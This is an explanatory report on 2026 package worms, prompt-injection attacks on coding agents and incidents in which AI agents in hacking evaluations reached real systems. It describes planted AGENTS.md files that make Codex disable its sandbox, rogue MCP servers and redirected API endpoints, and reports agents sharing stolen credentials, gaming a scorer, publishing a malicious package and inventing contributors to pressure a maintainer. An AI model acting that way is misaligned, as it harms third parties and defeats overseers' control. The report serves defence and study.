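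News reports, including Infosecurity Magazine's *ChainDrop Worm Hits 400+ npm Packages with Two Billion Monthly Installs*, also gave a figure of two billion monthly downloads. This is about right, since the weekly downloads Likhith lists for the first 11 packages add up to about 515 million, or 2.2 billion a month. Elastic Security Labs' *Shai-Hulud strikes again* gives a lower total of 1.3 billion for the maintainer's packages, but the five packages it lists already reach that number without file-entry-cache, which had another 557 million.

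But the two billion figure is a poor measure of the damage. Almost all of it comes from the 11 packages that the attacker poisoned by hand, so it is of little use for judging how far the worm spread. It also counts a month of normal downloads across all versions, whereas keyv 6.0.0 was the current release for about 100 minutes.

The 433 other packages are better evidence of the worm's own reach. They belonged to at least a dozen unrelated organisations. The software company ServiceTitan had 141 poisoned packages under its name, while Deliveroo and Picsart had two each. When one credential can publish hundreds of an organisation's internal components on npm, a worm that steals it can poison far more packages than it could with the credential of a maintainer who has one library.

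Likhith also looked for victims among about 44,000 public build runs that StepSecurity's software had monitored over eight hours. Apart from StepSecurity's own tests, ten runs had contacted the worm's server, all from Backstage, an open-source portal for software developers. Backstage had a lockfile, which fixes the exact version of every dependency, but the affected jobs tested building a new application from scratch, which fetched the latest versions instead. The worm ran, but the jobs used no stored secrets and held only the temporary `GITHUB_TOKEN`. Likhith found no evidence that Backstage lost any credentials.

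ChainDrop could also write commands into the settings of Claude Code and the code editor VS Code, so that opening an infected project could start the worm again.

### Tensorlake and the revoked token

On 8 October 2026 a related worm appeared in the npm package of Tensorlake, a service that runs AI agents and the code they write in isolated environments. According to *Shai-Hulud Burrows Into The Software Supply Chain* (2026), a summary by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the worm was discovered about 11 minutes after publication. The package averaged 12,000 downloads a week, or roughly 13 every 11 minutes.

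Tensorlake's isolation did not stop the worm, because the package's install hook ran outside it, on developers' own laptops and servers. According to Trent, this version skipped most build pipelines, which suggests that its makers were targeting developers' machines. It searched for browser passwords and cryptocurrency wallets as well as the usual tokens.

Under certain conditions, the worm also monitored a stolen GitHub token and, if the owner revoked it, could run code designed to erase the owner's home directory. The standard advice is to revoke stolen tokens immediately, but in this case researchers advised victims to remove the monitoring program first and then revoke the tokens from a clean machine. This gives the thief a little more time to use them.

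It is hard to tell how real this threat was. ChainDrop carried similar code, but analysts disagreed about it. Likhith describes a monitor that the worm installs after sending off its stolen data. Microsoft also found the destructive code, but only on a conditional path. Unit 42 decrypted the installer in its sample and found that nothing in the program called it. The variants may have differed, or some analysts may have described what the code could do without seeing it happen. Mishcon de Reya does not mention any Tensorlake user who lost files this way. The advice to remove the monitor first is still sensible, since doing so takes little effort and could prevent the loss of a home directory.

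### Microsoft's agent-framework, 17 November 2026

On 17 November an attacker released two malicious versions of `agent-framework` on PyPI. It is the official package for Microsoft's Python toolkit for building AI agents. The attack was a credential theft and apparently not a worm, since none of the analyses describes code that republished itself. It is still important because the malicious code tried to obtain credentials that did not yet exist.

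The attacker uploaded version 1.26.1 at 20:35 UTC. Endor Labs' *agent-framework compromised* reports that the company's scanner detected each release within three minutes of publication. PyPI quarantined version 1.26.1 after 31 minutes, which stopped people from installing it. Two minutes later the attacker uploaded version 1.26.2. PyPI removed that version after about eight minutes, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft's official Agent Framework Python package on PyPI hijacked*.

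Quarantining a release does not revoke the right to publish another, so the attacker could upload a second version using whatever access they had used for 1.26.1. The attacker made the second version less conspicuous by restoring a file that the first had altered and moving the code's trigger to a new file.

Both versions ran whenever Python started, through the same kind of `.pth` file as the second LiteLLM release. npm's new rule against unapproved install hooks would not have applied, because both versions were on a different registry and their code was not an install hook. Both kept their dependency on Microsoft's genuine core package, so the toolkit kept working normally.

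Help Net Security's *Credential stealer slipped into Microsoft’s official Python agent framework* describes two ways the code looked for access. The first was ordinary theft, in which it copied environment variables whose names suggested they held secrets, read the environments of up to 300 other running programs, and collected credential files for tools such as Git, Docker, npm and Azure, Microsoft's cloud service.

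The second was to request new tokens. A program that runs on Azure can have a managed identity, which lets it request a short-lived token whenever it needs one, without a stored password. Build jobs on GitHub and on Azure DevOps, Microsoft's own build service, can get OIDC tokens in a similar way. The malicious code in both versions requested Azure tokens, and 1.26.2 also sent requests to GitHub. Because the code ran inside the victim's environment, these requests would come from a workload that was authorized to make them. The tokens would have given access to storage, key vaults and Azure's AI services, among other things, according to IT-Administrator's *Microsoft-Paket auf PyPI stiehlt Zugangsdaten*.

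StepSecurity cautioned that the code only attempted these requests, and nobody has confirmed that any service issued a token. If one did, changing every stored password afterwards would not cancel it. Eric Paulsen of Coder, a company that sells development environments, told Help Net Security that a build system able to request new tokens "is itself a credential". Replacing stored secrets with short-lived identity tokens is still good advice because it makes a stolen file much less useful, but malicious code already running inside an authorised job could request a token itself.

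The number of victims is unknown. The package has about 190,000 downloads a month across all versions. TechRadar estimated around 150 malicious downloads, based on an average of about 287 downloads an hour. That estimate fits the 31 minutes the first release was online and seems to leave out the second release. At the same rate, the full 39 minutes for both releases would give closer to 190. Both estimates assume that everyone downloaded the newest version.

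The reports also do not explain how the attacker gained the right to publish. Microsoft told The Register that it had made some repositories private while it reviewed them (Infobae's *Una herramienta de Microsoft escondía malware capaz de robar claves de GitHub*, 2026). The project's own repository was still closed at the end of November, and Microsoft could not say when it would reopen (ETN's *Microsoftin Python-paketista tehtiin Troijan hevonen*). The entry in GitHub's public security advisory database does not link the attack to any known campaign (ENTER.CO's *agent-framework, el paquete de Microsoft en PyPI que robó credenciales*).

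In an earlier attack, on 19 May 2026, somebody published three malicious versions of durabletask, Microsoft's Python library for long-running jobs. SafeDep's *Malicious durabletask on PyPI* traces them to a stolen PyPI token, because the GitHub repository showed no matching commits and no release workflow had run that day. StepSecurity reports that Microsoft confirmed the compromise and withdrew the versions. A stolen token may also explain the November attack, but the published evidence doesn't settle this.

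### A reproduction number for worms

In epidemiology, the reproduction number, R, is the average number of people each infected person infects. An outbreak tends to grow if R is above 1 and die out if R is below 1. The same reasoning applies to a package worm if we count stolen publishing credentials instead of infected people.

In the simplest version, each stolen credential lets the worm poison k packages, and one person installs each of them. If an installation exposes another usable publishing credential with probability p, then

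R = k × p

A credential for 30 packages and a probability of 1 in 200 give R = 0.15, and the worm soon dies out. But people usually install a package more than once before the registry removes it. If they install each poisoned package r times an hour, and it stays available for T hours, then

R = k × r × T × p

The table uses r = 2 and p = 1/200 as illustrative values, not estimates. The package counts have slightly more basis, because ChainDrop's worm poisoned 407 packages under 14 organisation or project names, an average of 29 per name, with 141 in the largest group. Eleven minutes is how long it took to detect the Tensorlake release.

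| Packages per credential (k) | Removed after 4 hours | Removed after 1 hour | Removed after 11 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.12 | 0.03 | 0.006 |
| 30 | 1.2 | 0.3 | 0.06 |
| 141 | 5.6 | 1.4 | 0.26 |

With 30 packages per credential, the worm keeps growing if removal takes four hours and dies out if it takes one. Restricting each token to three packages has a larger effect and would stop the worm even if removal took four hours. The factors multiply, so cutting either the number of packages or the removal time tenfold cuts R tenfold. If R stays below 1, one stolen credential leads to an average total of 1/(1 − R) stolen credentials, including the first, or about 1.4 when R = 0.3.

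Limiting a publishing token to one package helps much less if that package is very popular. For such packages, how quickly a poisoned version is removed matters far more than the token's scope. The package keyv, for example, has about 154 million downloads a week, or more than 900,000 an hour. If only one download in a million took the poisoned version and exposed a new publishing credential, the worm would gain almost one credential an hour from a token that covered only keyv.

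The number of packages per group also varied widely around the average. Half of the 14 groups in ChainDrop had five packages or fewer, while one had about a third of the total. Most stolen credentials would therefore lead to only a few poisoned packages, and the worm would grow mainly in bursts when it reached a large organisation. Two outbreaks with the same R could look very different, depending on how early the worm reached one.

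The least certain input is p. The Backstage runs show that the worm can run many times without finding a usable credential, but they all came from one project, so they are a weak basis for an estimate. Where installation hooks don't run, p is close to zero for worms that rely on them. npm 12, which blocks these hooks by default, had been out for only a few weeks when ChainDrop struck, and Microsoft's first recommendation is to upgrade to it.

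Nobody has published a measured R for ChainDrop, and one would be hard to calculate from the public evidence because that requires knowing which victim infected which. According to Elastic Security Labs, the worm's main file had one name in the packages poisoned directly and another in those the worm reached later. This separates the first generation from the rest, but not the second from the third. One stolen credential may also have given access to several packages, or one organisation may have lost several credentials.

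### Attacks that nobody reports

The incident reports leave no real doubt that the mechanism works. Likhith ran the poisoned keyv release in a test build and recorded each step from the install hook to the search of the job's memory. Within four hours, accounts at at least a dozen unconnected organisations had published identical malicious code, which is hard to explain without automatic spread.

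These reports are much less useful for judging how often such attacks succeed. Only the operator could decrypt the stolen data, so researchers can see that a machine sent something but not how many working credentials it contained. Unit 42 found the worm running in 10 environments and identified 453 public GitHub repositories that matched its way of storing stolen data. These counts cover only what one company could observe, and there is no total from which to calculate a rate. Likhith's search covered a known total of 44,000 build runs, but the projects in it had all chosen to install security monitoring and may be more careful than most.

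Many of the reports also come from companies that sell protection against these attacks and so have a reason to publicise the ones their tools detect. Likhith and Unit 42 both explain which of their employers' products would have caught the worm. This commercial interest is no reason to doubt the technical findings, which several teams reached separately.

Worms are also unusually easy to notice because they spread so widely. ChainDrop poisoned hundreds of packages in a morning. A thief who used one stolen token to alter one little-known package could remain undetected for much longer. Unit 42 found that ChainDrop also contained a quieter routine, which would run only in the release workflow of opensearch-js, a library for connecting programs to a search engine. The routine would use that workflow's identity to publish a poisoned version without an install hook, then exit without collecting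 any credentials. The worm would do nothing in the project's other build jobs. Unit 42 never saw this routine run, and found it only because the rest of the worm had already attracted attention.

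## Reported attacks through coding agents

Malware that arrives through an install hook must include code to find secrets and send them out. A coding agent on the same laptop can already do both with the developer's access. Because the agent reads text as instructions, an attacker who gets it to read the right text may need very little code. The agent can also edit files that determine how it runs next time, so an attack can continue after the compromised session ends.

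In August 2025, attackers published malicious versions of Nx, a build tool for JavaScript projects, in an attack known as s1ngularity. The malware arrived as ordinary code in the package, then looked for AI command-line tools the victim had installed, such as Claude Code and Google's Gemini CLI. It turned off the tools' permission checks and prompted them to search the disk for valuable files.

Text alone can be enough to make a coding agent leak data. Help Net Security's *Hidden instructions in README files can make AI agents leak data* covers tests on README files, which explain how to set up a project. Researchers added a harmful step that looked like normal set-up, and agents sent sensitive data to outside servers in up to 85% of cases. That was the highest rate, not the average, but an attacker who can plant the same text in many projects could still succeed at a much lower rate.

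### Cline and the agent that answered bug reports

A vulnerability in Cline, an open-source coding assistant, resembled the earlier example of a bug report with a passage addressed to agents. In December 2025, Cline's developers added a workflow that started Claude whenever somebody opened an issue on GitHub, to give users a quick first response. The workflow gave Claude a broad set of tools and too many permissions, according to The Hacker News' *Cline CLI 2.3.0 Supply Chain Attack Installed OpenClaw on Developer Systems* (2026). The security researcher Adnan Khan found that anyone with a GitHub account could put instructions in an issue's title and get the agent to run commands. An attacker could then tamper with the project's build cache to reach the tokens used to publish Cline.

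On 17 February 2026, somebody used a stolen npm token to publish a new version of Cline's command-line tool, with an added hook that installed OpenClaw, a popular AI agent that people run on their own machines. The version was available for about eight hours and had roughly 4,000 downloads. A researcher at Endor Labs considered the impact low, because OpenClaw is not malicious and the hook did not start its background service.

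The thief may well have used the route Khan found, but The Hacker News could not establish who was responsible. Cline has since added support for publishing with OIDC tokens. Strangers can still write issue titles, though, so the permissions of any agent that reads them matter.

### An instruction file in a Downloads folder

In October 2026 Forever Security, a company that sells monitoring for AI agents, stopped a customer's coding agent from installing `function-color`, a known malicious npm package. The company's *Markdown Is the New Executable* traces the install command to an `AGENTS.md` file in the customer's Downloads folder, where the agent was working. The file was aimed at Codex and looked like ordinary engineering guidelines, with the harmful instructions near the end.

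Developers normally have some reason to trust an instruction file, because they or their colleagues put it in the project. The Downloads folder is different, because a web page can save a file there under any name. Operating systems ask for approval before running a downloaded program, but that protection does not cover a text file that an agent reads.

Forever demonstrated this route with a page that started a download when the visitor clicked away. According to *AGENTS.md in Downloads* (David, 2026), the news site BleepingComputer tried the page and got a harmless `AGENTS.md`. By default, Chrome, Edge and Firefox save such a file without asking where to put it, but show a notification. Brave asked the user to approve the download.

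The demonstration shows that a website could have planted the customer's file, but Forever could not determine how the file arrived. Somebody might, for instance, have unpacked it from an archive.

Claude Code is exposed to such files too. KIberblick's *AGENTS.md im Downloads-Ordner kapert Agenten* (2026) explains that, since September 2026, Claude Code has read `AGENTS.md` where there is no `CLAUDE.md`. It also looks in every folder above the one where it starts, so a file in Downloads can affect a session started in any subfolder.

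### How Codex changed its own settings

Forever's researchers ran the customer's file unchanged in an isolated virtual machine. They opened Codex in the folder and gave it a task. Before starting, Codex edited its own configuration file to add an MCP server whose name suggested a set of project tools.

An MCP server can be a program on the developer's machine, which the agent starts by running a command in its configuration. In this case, the command installed `function-color`. Anyone who controls such a configuration entry can therefore choose a command for Codex to run.

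By default, Codex runs in a sandbox, a restricted environment enforced by the operating system, and has no network access, according to OpenAI's *Codex — full documentation*. The attack got around these limits by having Codex start a second Codex process with the sandbox and approval prompts turned off. Accounts differ on where the option to turn them off came from. David attributes it to an instruction in the planted file, while KIberblick quotes Forever as saying that the model wrote it itself. If the model did write it, blocking that instruction would not be enough.

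The configuration file applies to the whole computer, so every later Codex session would run the attacker's command, whichever project the user opened. Suppose the maintainer of the date library opens Codex in Downloads on Monday to sort some files. On Tuesday she opens it in the library's folder, which contains nothing suspicious, and the command still runs. The planted text has to influence the model only once, because from then on the program around the model reads the configuration and starts the server without giving the model a chance to refuse.

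Under the `Auto` preset, Codex should ask before editing a file outside the working folder. Neither KIberblick nor Help Net Security's *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* mentions whether anyone approved the first edit in Forever's tests, so it is hard to tell how well the preset would protect an ordinary user.

Even a successful installation might have done little damage. The original file started the installation through a macOS job launcher, but David describes the campaign behind `function-color` as one that delivers malware to Windows. The same method would work with a different package, however.

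### The Claude Code test

Forever also tested whether Claude Code had a similar weakness, using another `CLAUDE.md` file. Claude was much harder to fool, and the attack that worked had a different aim. The file asked Claude to change the setting that determines where Claude Code sends its requests to the model. It described the new address, which belonged to a server the researchers controlled, as a company's internal gateway.

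Every request carries the user's login token. The researchers captured one, sent it to Anthropic's real service and got access to the account without running any code on the victim's machine. The next time Claude Code started in the same folder, their server could pose as the model and send commands to run outside the sandbox. The file also contained instructions for Claude to start a helper agent, which would connect to the new address immediately and let the attacker run code without waiting for another session. Unlike the Codex change, this one applied only to the folder where Claude made it.

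| Test | Reported success |
|---|---|
| Codex changes its settings and runs the planted command | More than 90% |
| Claude Code redirects its requests to the attacker's server | About 50% |
| Claude Code runs the attacker's commands in the same session | About 20% |

Help Net Security and KIberblick report all three percentages, and Clubic reports the first two, but none gives the number of times Forever ran each test. The precision of the percentages depends heavily on that number. If the attack on Claude Code worked in five of ten attempts, a 95% confidence interval would run from about 19% to 81%. With 50 successes in 100 attempts, it would run from about 40% to 60%. The Codex figure also comes mostly from tests with a harmless stand-in that opened a calculator, and the researchers ran the real package only once.

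Even the lowest of these rates would be useful to an attacker, because a planted file stays in the folder and the attack can repeat in every session run there. If the attack succeeds in one session in five and the sessions are independent, the chance of at least one success in five sessions is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. The actual chance would be lower if the user noticed an early failed attempt and deleted the file.

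The attack failed in the other half of the Claude Code tests, but the reason is unclear. KIberblick credits the approval prompt, but Claude also often refuses changes that look wrong. An approval prompt helps only if somebody reads it and says no, and some ways of running an agent have no such prompts. The security company Backslash found that Codex's mode for unattended work follows `AGENTS.md` before the user's request, without asking for approval of each command.

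In Forever's data, about half of customers run a coding agent in the Downloads folder at least sometimes, and Clubic reports more than 1,300 starts of Claude Code from that folder. Each customer is presumably a company, so it could be counted because one developer did this once. The figures therefore show that many companies have developers who do this, but not how common it is among developers.

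### Whether the vendors have anything to fix

According to KIberblick, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had commented by 27 October. Clubic says both companies recommend starting agents in the relevant project's folder and leaving approvals and the sandbox on. This advice may have come from their general guidance, which is similar.

Forever says there is "nothing here for OpenAI or Anthropic to patch", because an agent that follows the instructions in its folder is working as designed, like a browser that displays a phishing page. But the comparison does not quite support that conclusion, because browser makers do warn people about known phishing pages. Windows and macOS can mark files that came from the web, and an agent could check for that mark before following an instruction file. It could also ask for confirmation before starting in the Downloads folder.

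NVIDIA's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* describes how the company's red team built a malicious library that checked whether it was running in the environment of OpenAI's Codex and, if so, wrote an `AGENTS.md` file. Codex followed the file's instructions, adding a five-minute delay to the program it was working on and leaving the change out of its summary for reviewers. OpenAI concluded that the attack did not significantly raise the risk beyond that of any compromised dependency.

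OpenAI has a point, since the attacker could already run code through the library. But that code ran in a container, and the agent had no internet access. The agent's changes to the source can get out of the container, because if a reviewer relies on the summary and accepts them, they enter the repository and then the next release.

### Project settings that run code

An attacker who relies on an instruction file needs the model to follow it, but a settings file can make a coding agent run a command regardless of what the model does. Claude Code, for example, can run a command at the start of every session, which teams might use to prepare a project. The settings may be in the project folder, so anyone who can change the repository can choose the command that runs for everyone who opens it in Claude Code.

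The Miasma worm, which also infected the Red Hat packages mentioned earlier, used this feature in June 2026. SafeDep's *Config Files That Run Code* examines one commit to mantine-datatable, a component for displaying tables. The commit looked like a routine dependency update by GitHub's automation. It added a 4.3 MB program that unpacked a credential stealer, and five small files that started the program.

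Across the campaign, SafeDep found seven kinds of launcher file, for Claude Code, Gemini, Cursor, VS Code and three package managers. All contained the same short command. Some ran it when a developer installed dependencies or ran tests, and others when the developer opened the folder or started an agent session. SafeDep counted 121 affected repositories.

A campaign called testmetest used the same method in October. SafeDep first found 18 related npm packages and thought the attackers controlled all the accounts involved. JFrog, another security company, later found 25 package names and 82 versions, some of them harmless, according to IlSoftware.it. JFrog also found the attackers' files in 42 GitHub repositories belonging to 11 legitimate owners, with activity going back to July.

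These numbers depended heavily on the search method. The main malicious files were about 13 MB each, and GitHub's code search did not index them. JFrog first found traces in 26 repositories, and found 42 only after it examined the stored Git objects directly and checked the owners' other projects. Other campaigns that hide their code this way could be larger than a simple search shows.

Targeted attackers use settings files as well. Google Cloud describes a malicious task file for Cursor that its analysts linked to a threat actor they were already tracking. The file was in a folder named `coding-challenge`, which suggests a fake test for job applicants. Security engines failed to detect it for several days after it was first submitted for scanning. Such a file can consist of a short command that downloads the real malware, which gives a scanner little to recognise.

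In most of these tools, the user must first confirm that they trust the folder. SafeDep objects that developers click through this prompt without reading it. Mindgard's *Approve Once, Exploit Forever* found that Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI can keep trusting a folder after its settings have changed. A developer might approve a safe project in January and download a malicious commit in March without seeing another prompt.

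Antunovic writes in the blog post *Approve Once, Exploit Forever* that all three vendors closed the report without shipping a fix. Anthropic and OpenAI classed it as informational, and Google marked it "Won't Fix". Mindgard recommends basing trust on the settings' content instead of the folder's location, so that any change to a command would need fresh approval. This seems right, and npm already does something similar when it limits approval of an install hook to one version of a package.

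A trust check needs to cover every setting that can start a program. Datadog Security Labs found that Codex required a second trust review for command hooks before the first prompt, but not for MCP servers defined in the project's settings. A local MCP server is also a program, so an attacker could use one to run code before the user typed anything.

### SANDWORM_MODE and the rogue MCP server

In February 2026, researchers at the security company Socket found a worm called SANDWORM_MODE in 19 npm packages from two publishers. Like the worms described earlier, it stole credentials and used them to spread. It also added a rogue MCP server to Claude Desktop and the code editors Cursor, VS Code and Windsurf.

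An MCP server gives the agent descriptions of its tools, which the model reads as text. A malicious server can include instructions in these descriptions, and the user may never see them. *Заражает Claude, Cursor и VS Code через поддельный MCP-сервер* (Antipov, 2026) reports that one such server made AI assistants read and hand over SSH keys, npm tokens and Amazon cloud credentials. Attackers can use malicious skills in public marketplaces in a similar way.

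The worm could already run code on the machine, so it did not need an assistant to read these files, but using one likely made the activity look normal. CrowdStrike, a security company, studied 14 kinds of activity by the worm and found a noticeable signal for nine. Only two of its detection rules were precise enough to use for customer alerts. Coding agents and build systems also run commands, open credential files and push code to repositories, so a rule that flags these actions would produce many false alarms.

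SANDWORM_MODE was also hard to trace to its source. On developers' machines, some of its functions waited 48 to 96 hours before starting, by which time the developer might have forgotten installing the package. In build systems, they started immediately. The worm changed Git's settings so that new and cloned projects received malicious hooks, which could remain after someone removed the original package.

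### Tampered agent software

Attackers can also replace part of the agent's own software. On 29 October 2026, a poisoned version of Anthropic's Claude Code extension reached users of Cursor, a code editor based on VS Code. Help Net Security's *Claude Code extension poisoned with persistent SSH backdoor* reports that the poisoned version was available for about 11 hours and affected at most 5,000 Cursor users.

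Accounts differ on where users got the malicious extension. Phorion, the security company that discovered it, reported finding it on Open VSX, a public marketplace for editors that cannot use Microsoft's own store. Cursor's notice refers to Cursor's own marketplace. Ax Sharma of Manifold Security disputes reports that the version on Open VSX was also compromised. Cursor found no evidence that Anthropic's official distribution was affected, and has said that Anthropic did not develop the malicious version.

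The extension's malicious code ran as soon as the editor loaded it. It added the attacker's key to the list of keys allowed to log in over SSH, a standard way to control a computer remotely. It then opened a connection from the victim's machine to the attacker's server, which the attacker could use to reach the machine. The code could survive a restart, and removing the extension did not remove it.

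It also sent the attacker the names of up to 40 environment variables that looked like credentials, but not their values. Such a list would help an attacker decide which machines to enter first. The backdoor worked only if SSH was running, and a faulty check often kept the code from starting SSH on Macs. Cursor added that, for most Mac and Windows users, extensions lack the administrator rights needed for this step. At most 5,000 users received the extension, and an attacker could probably have entered far fewer of their machines.

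This attack did not require a model to follow an instruction. The usual advice to install only from known publishers would not have helped, because the extension appeared under the genuine listing. Sharma pointed out that automatic updates and agents increasingly install such software, so there may be no person checking it.

An npm package called `codexui-android` provided a working remote interface for Codex and reached more than 29,000 weekly downloads. About a month after its release, an update began stealing Codex login tokens, including one that does not expire, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI Codex tool with over 29,000 downloads*. The malicious code never appeared in the source on GitHub, so developers could not have found it by reading the source there.

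### Malware that asks a model to rewrite it

An agent that changes its settings is different from malware that uses a language model to change its own code. The best-known example of such malware is PROMPTFLUX, a malicious script that Google's threat intelligence group described in November 2025. It contained routines for requesting new code from Google's Gemini model to help it avoid detection. Google judged that the script was still in development and had no demonstrated ability to compromise a victim's device or network.

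The same report described a program called PROMPTSTEAL, which Russian state hackers had used against targets in Ukraine. It queried a model for commands to run on the victim's machine, but it did not rewrite itself.

Attackers in the 2026 campaigns against coding tools used older methods to change their malware's appearance. JFrog found ten versions of the large file used in testmetest. The versions used different encodings and keys, but all ten unpacked to exactly the same malicious program. SafeDep saw the same pattern in successive waves of Miasma and in unrelated campaigns. There is no documented case in the 2026 attacks described above of a model rewriting the malware on a victim's machine.

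Attackers have practical reasons to prefer the older methods. Re-encoding a file takes little effort, works without a network connection and leaves the program's behaviour unchanged. Malware that depends on a hosted model needs an account that the provider can close, and the model may return code that does not work. Attackers could also use a model to prepare new versions on their own machines before releasing them, and researchers examining the finished files might not be able to tell.

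## Reported cases of agents using credentials beyond their task

Within ten days in July 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, each discovered that agents had used accounts and credentials outside their task. Unlike in the attacks above, nobody had planted a file, package or message to mislead the agents. All three organisations found this in tests of hacking ability, which they ran without some of the safeguards in the versions customers use.

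### Hugging Face, July 2026

In July, OpenAI tested an unreleased research model and GPT-5.6 Sol on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which a model must find and exploit software flaws. The agents were supposed to work in isolation and to install packages only through Artifactory, a server that keeps copies of packages from public registries.

According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, many of these agents shared one Artifactory credential, which OpenAI had issued so that they could fetch packages. Since May, agents had also used it to leave each other notes on the server. They didn't need to exploit a vulnerability to do this because the credential let them write files. In late June, one agent obtained an administrator token for the server, and another used the token to create a lasting user account there. OpenAI took the server offline on 5 July, revoked the agents' credentials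 and stopped giving the shared credential to new jobs. Testing resumed two days later, and the agents soon had a new place to leave each other messages.

On 10 July, an agent found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset. It confirmed that the accounts had write access to the platform and posted the credentials on the board. Over the next three days, agents combined exposed credentials with flaws in Hugging Face's systems. They ran code on 41 of the workers that process datasets, downloaded four private code repositories and gained the equivalent of administrator access to one cluster.

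OpenAI asked two outside groups, the evaluator METR and the safety organisation Redwood Research, to study the agents' behaviour. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counts about 1,200 agents on the board between 7 and 13 July, each from a separate sandbox. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, they exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and about 700 agents took part in the attack. Within four hours the agents had a cheat that worked on every ExploitGym task. They spent the following days trying to get the scorer to accept it. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

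METR investigated only those seven days, at OpenAI's request, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The investigators could not query the research model behind most of the activity, and they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, itself a minor participant, to read the transcripts. LessWrong readers of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* quoted a footnote about one resulting error. An agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to a private Hugging Face repository under an innocuous description, and the model analysing the transcript failed to make clear that the change was malicious. Deciding which agents joined an attack takes more interpretation than counting messages.

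### A package on PyPI and three organisations

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six runs in which its Claude models entered the real systems of three organisations. The models were doing capture-the-flag exercises, in which they had to break into a made-up company's network and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Their prompts said they had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the firm that built the exercises.

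In one run, the made-up company's instructions for new developers named a Python package that did not exist. The model Mythos 5 registered an account on the real PyPI and published a malicious package under that name. PyPI's security systems removed it after about an hour, but 15 real systems had run it by then. One was a security company's scanner, which installs new packages to check them for malware. The package sent the scanner's credentials to Mythos 5, which used them to get further into the security company's infrastructure. The security company had no connection with the exercise.

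In four other runs, an older model, Opus 4.7, attacked a company whose web domain matched the name of the fictional target. It extracted credentials and reached a database holding several hundred rows of production data. A third model, which Anthropic has not released, broke into another organisation's web application.

The models reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. Opus 4.7 recognised in its written reasoning that its target was real and carried on. Mythos 5 noted early that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay", then concluded that it was in a simulation. The unreleased model stopped. Anthropic cautions against reading a trend into three cases. In a later update, Anthropic counted four incidents and reported that a much larger search, in which Claude reviewed 9.2 million transcripts, had found no others as serious.

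### One agent, several contributors

AISI ran seven models on two simulated networks in 122 runs, with internet access so that they could download tools. In 10 of the runs, according to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs (21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol took two, in one of its 35 runs (3%). The runs were not independent, however, because most of the actions belonged to one sustained line of activity.

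In the most serious case, Mythos 5 proposed malicious code to a public open-source project on GitHub. It researched the maintainers, invented several contributors and used them to press one maintainer to accept the code. It timed their endorsements to look like independent feedback, according to The Record. The maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm but noted that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

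Mythos 5 also left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge and explaining how to reuse its accounts. Later agents found and used the accounts.

The test's design contributed to this behaviour. The prompt identified the simulated networks as the target but, as OpenAI points out, did not specify how agents could use the open internet. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to conclude that the task had no legitimate solution. But agents also behaved this way in some correctly configured runs.

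### Supply-chain attacks in simulation

AISI later tested similar behaviour in a simulation. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that, with the filters that block cyberattacks switched off, GPT-6 Astra completed a supply-chain attack in 29.2% of its runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%, and the older GPT-5.5 never did. Astra still completed some attacks after AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope.

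According to Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain*, the testers first gave Astra a summary of earlier failed attempts. The model then invented contributors, sent harmless changes to build trust and got the simulation's reviewer to approve malicious code. The 29.2% figure therefore depends partly on how easily that reviewer could be persuaded, and the only real maintainer in these cases refused.

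Help Net Security does not give the number of runs. If AISI ran each model equally often, the smallest number of runs per model that gives both percentages is 48, with 14 completed attacks by Astra and three by Sol. The 95% confidence intervals would then be about 18% to 43% for Astra and 2% to 17% for Sol. With those numbers, Astra almost certainly completed attacks more often, but the size of the gap is uncertain.

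### What an access log could show

Most of these actions used working credentials or accounts, so the systems that received them had an identity to record.

| System | Identity it could record | Who was acting |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Artifactory server | The credential OpenAI issued for fetching packages | Any of a large number of agents |
| Hugging Face | One of its users | An agent in a test at OpenAI |
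| PyPI | A newly registered publisher | Mythos 5 |
| The security company | Its own scanner | Mythos 5 |
| GitHub | Several contributors | One agent, and later others that reused its accounts |

An investigator with only these records could not tell whether the actor was a person, an agent doing its assigned work or an agent acting outside its task. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July and attributed it to autonomous agents, but OpenAI did not connect it with its own tests until 20 July. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI made the connection when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials that OpenAI's agents had used and learned that Hugging Face had already done so.

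Giving every agent its own credential would have helped OpenAI work out which agent wrote which note, but it would not have helped Hugging Face, where the agents were using other people's accounts. Even correctly identifying the source of an action may not settle whether the action is allowed, because probing a network is easy to mistake for assigned work when the assignment is hacking. On 27 June, OpenAI's responders traced suspicious network activity to an ExploitGym evaluation, and the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it.

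Approvals can be just as ambiguous. In AISI's simulation, Astra often asked for permission before attacking and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes took this as consent, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. The attack could look authorised in a log that recorded only the request and the reply.

The law firm Lowenstein Sandler advises companies to check whether they can reconstruct an agent's instructions, tools, credentials, outside contacts and approvals from their records. This is a better test than checking whether each login was valid. A transcript of the agent's reasoning and actions would fill many gaps in those records, but it needs checking too. According to noze, METR found that 7% of the transcripts it examined from the Hugging Face incident were spoofed.

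### From hacking tests to ordinary work

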